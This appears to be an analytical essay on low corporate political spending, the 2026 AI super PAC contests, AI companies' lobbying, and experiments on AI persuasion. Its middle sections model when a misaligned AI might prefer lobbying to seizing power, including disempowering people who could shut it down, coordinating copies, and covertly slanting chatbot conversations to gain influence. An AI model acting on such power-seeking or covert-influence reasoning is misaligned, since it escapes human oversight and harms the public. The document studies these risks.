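They also used a change in immigration law as a test. In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Congress had set the date years earlier, so lobbying did not cause the timing. In a group of 171 companies that do a lot of research, the share lobbying on skilled immigration doubled from 6 to 12 per cent in a year. Every company that lobbied on it in 2004 had lobbied on something in 2003. Among all 3,260 companies, only Nike took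 up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

That is strong evidence that newcomers face some barrier, but the barrier may not be the cost of starting. Microsoft was already lobbying for more visas, and a smaller software company could leave the lobbying to it or join a coalition such as Compete America. Kerr and colleagues found that their estimates of persistence barely changed when they accounted for spending by other companies in the industry. This is some evidence against free riding, though not in the visa case itself.

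Start-up costs matter most to companies with little to gain. If starting costs $300,000, a company that expects to make $50,000 a year from lobbying needs six years to recover that, while a company that expects $5 million a year needs about three weeks. So a Fortune 500 company that doesn't lobby probably expects to gain little from it. If every dollar spent on lobbying returned $220, the median newcomer's $74,000 would bring in about $16 million in the first year, and no plausible start-up cost would keep companies from lobbying.

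Abstention also explains little of the gap. If the 90 per cent of companies that never lobbied had each spent $164,000 a year, the median for those that did, they would have added about $480 million. That is less than a fifth of the $2.59 billion that all organisations spent on federal lobbying in 2006. And a start-up cost does not affect how much a company spends after paying it.

### Reputation and reluctance

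The fear of bad publicity that La Raja described works like another entry cost. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sees a 1 per cent chance that lobbying will cause a scandal that costs it 1 per cent of its value. The expected loss is $1 million, which is enough to deter the company from seeking a favour worth $500,000 but not one worth $100 million. A company can also reduce the risk by working through a trade association.

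Fred Smith, whose complaint about unreliable politicians appears above, thinks that scruples explain part of the restraint and that business leaders deserve credit for it. Some managers surely find lobbying distasteful. But a competitor without scruples could win favours and gain an advantage over them, so distaste should not keep a whole industry out of lobbying for long if the favours are valuable.

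Francesco Parisi replied to Smith in Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox* that staying out can be a rational response to strong competition. When r is so high that Tullock's formula implies rivals would spend more than the prize is worth, companies that can stay out will compete only some of the time, and occasionally nobody will claim a valuable rent. The argument requires money to have a very strong effect on outcomes, which most of the evidence on votes and lobbying contradicts. It also implies that companies will move in and out of lobbying, but Kerr and colleagues found that nine in ten companies that lobby in one year do so again the next.

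### Who joined in 2025

Lobbying rose in 2025, when many companies suddenly had more to lose. OpenSecrets counted 15,768 organisations that reported lobbying, up 12 per cent from 14,061 in 2024. Spending rose 11 per cent after inflation, so the average organisation spent about as much as before, roughly $320,000. Some of the largest spenders, including the US Chamber of Commerce, cut back.

These figures suggest that new clients were responsible for much of the rise, but probably not all. Spending grew by about $500 million, so the 1,707 additional organisations would have had to spend nearly $300,000 each to account for all of it. In the data from Kerr and colleagues, the median newcomer started with $74,000, or roughly $130,000 in today's money. If the newcomers of 2025 also started small, some older clients must have spent more.

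Much of the new business went to lobbyists close to President Trump. Sludge (2026) reports that Ballard Partners, led by one of his top fundraisers, signed more than 200 new federal clients in 2025. These clients paid about $55.6 million of the firm's $88.1 million in lobbying revenue, which had almost quadrupled in a year. But some of them may have lobbied through other firms before.

The same caution applies to tariffs. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* reports that more than 800 companies hired new lobbyists on trade in 2025, about twice the previous record, set in 2019. They included Walmart, which has lobbied for decades. Bloomberg Government also counted 18 per cent more filings on manufacturing and 14 per cent more on defence than in 2024.

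Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi, in *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, found that American firms lobbied more when imports from China increased competition in their industries. Most of the increase came from firms whose technology lagged behind the best in their industry. For these firms, protection was more attractive relative to innovation than it was for the leaders.

The 2004 cut in visas brought almost no new companies into lobbying, while the number of organisations that lobbied rose by 1,707 in 2025. The stakes in 2025 were larger and affected many more businesses, and the visa issue had attracted companies that were already lobbying. Start-up costs can keep a company from lobbying when it has little at stake, but they are unlikely to stop one with $100 million to gain if 1,707 more organisations could overcome them in a year.

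## How cheaply could an AI system buy political influence?

An AI system with money to spend would avoid some of the obstacles that keep companies' political budgets small. It would not have to persuade competitors to share the cost of a campaign, and it could do much of the lobbying itself. If political influence in America costs as little as the sugar and tax-break ratios suggest, such a system might get what it wanted from government for a few million dollars. This matters to AI safety researchers, who disagree about whether an advanced AI with its own goals would try to take power from people.

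### Would an AI need to seize power?

One hopeful argument is that an AI with money and modest goals, such as a secure supply of computing power, would hire lobbyists rather than try to seize power. Interest groups spend very little compared with the value of the decisions they care about, so such an AI could get the decisions it wanted lawfully. Trying to seize power would be dangerous for it, because people would probably shut it down if the attempt failed.

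Suppose an AI values one government decision at $1 billion and has no use for anything beyond it. If $10 million of lawful lobbying gave it a 60 per cent chance of getting that decision, the lobbying would be worth $590 million on average, after costs. A takeover with a 50 per cent chance of success would be worth only $500 million, because the AI would still gain only the $1 billion decision if it succeeded.

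The result changes if the AI's goals are ambitious. If it wanted as many resources as possible, control of the world economy might be worth $100 trillion to it, and a takeover attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be worth $100 billion.

The 60 per cent is just as doubtful, because small political budgets don't show that money buys decisions. Of the 538 energy policies in Kang's data, 45 became law, or about 8 per cent, and lobbying changed a policy's chances by 0.4 percentage points at most. So an AI that lobbied for a new policy worth $1 billion would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting it, for an expected value of about $90 million. A takeover with even a 10 per cent chance of success would then look better. The Tullock paradox therefore gives an AI a reason to prefer lobbying only if spending is low because influence is cheap, rather than because money buys little.

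The writers closest to this argument don't start from the Tullock paradox, and each deals with only part of it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein come nearest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that an AI without legal rights has little to lose by attacking people, because they can switch it off whenever they like, and that it would gain more from peaceful trade if it could own property, make contracts and sue. But political favours are less reliable than most things an AI might trade for, because courts won't enforce a legislator's promise as they would a contract for electricity, and Congress can repeal a favour it has granted.

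In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats money and influence as means to power. He suggests that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might get money by investing, selling products, stealing, or gaining influence over rich people. How much it could get would depend on its starting position, its abilities and its competition. If he is right, an AI might lobby until it was strong enough to seize power.

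In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann expect misaligned AIs to gain power at humanity's expense, partly because many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum. They also expect people to use their own power to disable or correct such systems, which gives the systems a reason to disempower people first. This conflict can raise the price of political influence. A sugar quota is cheap to defend because it costs each household only a few dollars a year. A law that forbade people to switch off a dangerous AI would have opponents with a great deal to lose, so an AI that lobbied for it would face a much more expensive contest.

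Even if lobbying replaced force, it might not be safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI planning a takeover. Companies that build AI already have a profit motive to resist some regulation. The paper also predicts growing incentives to use influence in one of these systems to gain influence in the others. If so, cheap lawful influence would be dangerous in itself, because each purchase could make the next one easier.

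### What the law allows

American law gives an AI system no way to spend money on politics in its own right. Federal election law lets individuals, companies, unions, associations and other groups of people give money, subject to the limits and bans that apply to each, and an AI system is none of these. Courts have refused to treat AI as a legal person in related areas of law. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that an inventor on a patent must be a human being, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) another held the same of the author of a copyrighted work. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

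An AI cannot own money, so every dollar it handles belongs to a person or company. If that owner uses software to decide where to donate, the donation still counts towards the owner's limit and appears under the owner's name, and the owner is responsible for any breach.

Two bans reinforce this. It is illegal to make a contribution in another person's name, to lend one's name for such a contribution, or to knowingly accept one. Violations involving large sums carry up to five years in prison. Foreign nationals, including foreign companies and governments but not US permanent residents, may not give or spend money in federal, state or local elections. Both bans apply whether a person or a program arranges the payment.

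Lobbying law has the same effect. The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays, so an AI can draft a brief but a human has to register. The report also has to name the client.

The hopeful argument therefore fails today for an AI acting for itself, because it has no lawful way to buy influence. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let an AI own money, but Congress would probably also have to change election law before the AI could donate it. For now, the question is how much influence an AI could gain for a person or company that lawfully uses it, and how much it might gain for itself if the law changed.

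### Which obstacles would remain

Several explanations for low political spending would not apply to such an AI. It would get no pleasure from meeting senators, so it would spend only where it expected a return. It would not free ride if it stood to collect the whole gain. Thousands of copies of the same system would not free ride either if they shared a goal, and Carlsmith thinks that copies could coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people do. AIs that worked for rival companies would have the same reason as those companies to let others pay. The cost of starting to lobby would matter little, because the median newcomer in the study by Kerr and colleagues spent only $74,000 in its first year.

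Extra spending would still bring a low return. Suppose an AI would gain $1 billion if its side won a dispute, an opponent would lose $1 billion, and each side spends $5 million. In the contest model, each budget is the best response to the other when responsiveness, r, is 0.02. If the AI raises its side's spending to $50 million and the opponent stays at $5 million, the AI's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. That increase is worth about $11.5 million and costs $45 million, an average return of 26 cents per extra dollar. To reach a 55 per cent chance, the AI would have to spend about $114 billion, more than a hundred times the prize.

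The same $45 million would achieve far more if political spending were low for another reason. In each of the three disputes in the table, the AI would gain $1 billion by winning and adds $45 million to what its side already spends.

| Why spending is low | Spending before (AI's side, other side) | Chance before | Chance after the AI adds $45 million | Other side's best reply | Chance after the reply |
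|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money has little effect (r = 0.02) | $5 million, $5 million | 50% | 51.2% | No change | 51.2% |
| Both sides free ride (r = 1) | $2.5 million, $2.5 million | 50% | 95% | $170 million, if it organises | 22% |
| The AI's side is weak (r = 1) | $98,000, $9.8 million | 1% | 82% | $167 million | 21% |

When r is 1, the AI's spending looks like a bargain until the other side reacts. The AI would then raise its own budget, until each side was spending $250 million, a quarter of the prize, for an even chance of winning it. The AI could still expect to make $250 million, which is a good return.

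Influence would stay cheap only if the AI's opponents could not organise. Suppose they are 100 firms in an industry, each with $10 million at stake and each deciding alone what to spend. If the AI spent $47.5 million, the first dollar any firm spent against it would be worth only about 21 cents to that firm, so none of them would spend anything. The AI would therefore get influence most cheaply where many people each lose a little, as with the sugar programme, because its opponents would free ride on one another and it would not.

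Politicians would also still fear voters, and that fear could be a larger obstacle for an AI than for a sugar company. If voters dislike AI, a legislator who takes its side loses more votes, so she will charge more for her support. She also has less reason to trust an AI's promise of future support, since the AI cannot sign a contract.

### What cheap lobbying labour is worth

An AI might do lobbyists' work for a small fraction of what they charge. In a 2023 essay, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that an AI that understood political networks could find the legislators with the most leverage over a policy and write to them. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) treats AI mainly as a technology that increases the power of its users, whether they are companies, campaigns or citizens' groups.

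In the contest model, cheaper labour has the same effect as a larger budget. If AI cut the cost of research and drafting by nine-tenths, a lobby with $5 million could buy work that now costs $50 million. With r at 0.02, its chance of winning would again rise only from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and would stay at 50 per cent if its opponent used AI too.

Kang's estimates suggest a larger gain. A coalition that would gain $800 million from defeating a policy would profit most by spending about $300,000, which would raise its chances of success by 0.13 percentage points. If its lobbying labour cost a tenth as much, its most profitable budget would be about $770,000, which would raise its chances by about 0.33 points. Its profit, before start-up costs, would rise from about $0.7 million to $1.9 million. Cheap labour would therefore make lobbying more profitable and probably more common, but whether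 the policy passed would still depend almost entirely on other things.

Those figures probably overstate the saving, because not all of a lobbyist's work can become cheap. Clients also pay for a former official's friendships and for her judgement of what a committee chair will accept. Legislators' time is also fixed. If every interest group can send a finished amendment and a forty-page analysis, a legislator's staff will have more to read in the same number of hours.

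### How much AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies are the nearest real case of an AI system buying influence, because they have a great deal at stake in Washington, plenty of money and the use of their own systems. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. It puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, half of it in 2026.

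The exact sum is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a total of $7.5 million, but the company filings it cites add up to only $5.8 million, with $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. It attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method. Meta spent $5.9 million in the quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

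The newer companies account for most of the growth. OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

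Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and the American Action Forum, a research group, classifies about half of them as attempts to reduce harm. Anthropic's lobbying filing covers export controls, child safety and a bill that would make data centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. OpenAI lobbied on security tests for its most advanced models and on antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

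These sums are tiny for the companies. Nvidia reported spending $6.04 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Its market value is about $6 trillion, so the lobbying would pay for itself if it raised that value by about one millionth. Nobody can detect such a small effect in a share price, so even Nvidia probably cannot tell whether it spends too little on lobbying.

### The AI super PACs

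The industry spent much more on elections, but on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which is backed by Anthropic, wants stricter safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the group did not spend the money on elections.

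| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending in 2025–26 | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own count) |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races not yet called) | 10 |
| Spending in the Bores primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the figure for spending on the primary comes from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Stan also cites the writer Molly White's tracker, which shows $79 million of AI super PAC money in 68 House and Senate contests. The two networks' totals add up to more, $117 million, probably because they include state elections, overheads and advertising that was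 not about a federal candidate.

Each network spent around $60 million. If each side valued the outcome of federal AI regulation at $10 billion, a modest assumption next to Nvidia's market value, the contest model for two equal rivals would put r at roughly 0.024. That is close to the 0.02 that would make money nearly powerless. But much of the money came from a few rich people, who may have cared more about the principle than the profits, and many companies with a stake in AI gave nothing. If they were free riding, r could be much higher.

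Alex Bores drew more of this money than anyone else. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act regulating developers of advanced AI, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He finished second, although the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him by nearly two to one.

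It is hard to say what Leading the Future bought with its $8.1 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have frightened other legislators, but NDTV Profit reports that the defeat also mobilised AI safety advocates and that OpenAI's employees protested. Brockman then cancelled a second gift of $25 million, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

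### What happened in November

Leading the Future's 41 victories are weak evidence of the power of its money, because it spent mostly in safe seats. Sledge reports that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The win rate of the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, which claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, is misleading for the same reason. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

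Results were worse in competitive races. On the day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve such races with a result. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them, and $74.7 million of the $103 million the PACs spent on the twelve races had backed the losing side.

The largest AI campaign spending of the general election was in South Carolina. Two super PACs with links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

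Voters' dislike of AI probably contributed. In an exit poll for NBC, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped decide key races. But Republicans lost almost everywhere, and *US midterms: Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* (The Straits Times, 2026) also cites the cost of living and the war in Iran. Most of the AI money in close races went to Republicans, so nobody can separate any penalty for taking AI money from the party's bad year.

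Winners did not always support what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, has called for federal guardrails. The same problem of broken promises lowers the value of any political favour, and here it appeared before some winners had taken office.

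Leading the Future may still get what it wants, because it mainly needs Congress to do nothing. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If no federal law passes before 2028, the network will appear to have succeeded, although most bills die anyway. An AI that wanted only to preserve existing rules would have the same advantage, but it would also struggle to show that its money had made the difference.

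### Where technology money did better

In California, technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state elections, and at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in the legislature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Two committees, one funded mostly by Meta and Google and the other mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, accounted for 30 per cent of all outside spending on legislative races.

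The money may have changed the result of one contest. In April, Ada Briceño, a labour leader running for the state Assembly, had a clear lead in her own internal polls over Mark Pulido, her closest Democratic rival. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million to attack her and promote him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced to the general election and she did not. Her polls are weak evidence of how she would have done without the attacks. But few voters know much about candidates for a state legislature, so advertising should work better there than in a Senate race.

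Party loyalty matters less in such contests too. The money mostly helped moderate Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026), so the choice was often between two candidates from the same party. Even there, the money sometimes failed. In a district north of San Francisco, the candidate whom Larsen's committee supported was trailing Jackie Elward, who favours moratoriums on AI. The political scientist David McCuan thinks the early spending against Elward made her better known.

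Meta seems to have decided that it had given too much. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (The Daily Beast, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Meta put $65 million into four super PACs and took $25 million back in the summer of 2026. A company spokesperson described the refunds as adjustments. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If another dollar of spending had brought several dollars' worth of policy benefits, Meta and Brockman would have had strong reason to keep spending.

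### Could AI replace money with persuasion?

Campaigns and interest groups spend much of their money on people and advertisements that try to change minds. A more persuasive AI might need far less money. The best evidence comes from Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

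In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Change in participants' ratings | AI's advantage over them |
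|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for beating the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a further eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

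The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally, but only 12 under those limits. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. That matters if the AI is misaligned, because deception helps an AI gain influence through both persuasion and coercion, as the survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues.

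The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had discussed something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations. An AI that wanted to influence an election this way would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or repeatedly.

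The setting also made persuasion easier than it is in politics. The participants had all volunteered, received about £12 an hour, and gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention. AI makes the persuader's labour nearly free, but campaigns must still compete for voters' attention. The experiments also measured opinions on single policies rather than votes, and £1 is a small stake.

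Legislators are even harder to persuade. The experiments didn't include any, but the AI's advantage was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Members of Congress also have staff who check claims, party leaders to answer to and public records to defend.

Persuasive AI would also be available to both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists could use it to compete with richer rivals. If the sugar programme's opponents could organise millions of households at almost no cost, the growers would lose one of their main advantages.

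Equal access would not make influence equal, because developers decide which positions their systems will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a developer or a misaligned system slanted those conversations, it would not need to buy advertising, and its influence would not appear in lobbying reports or FEC filings. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.
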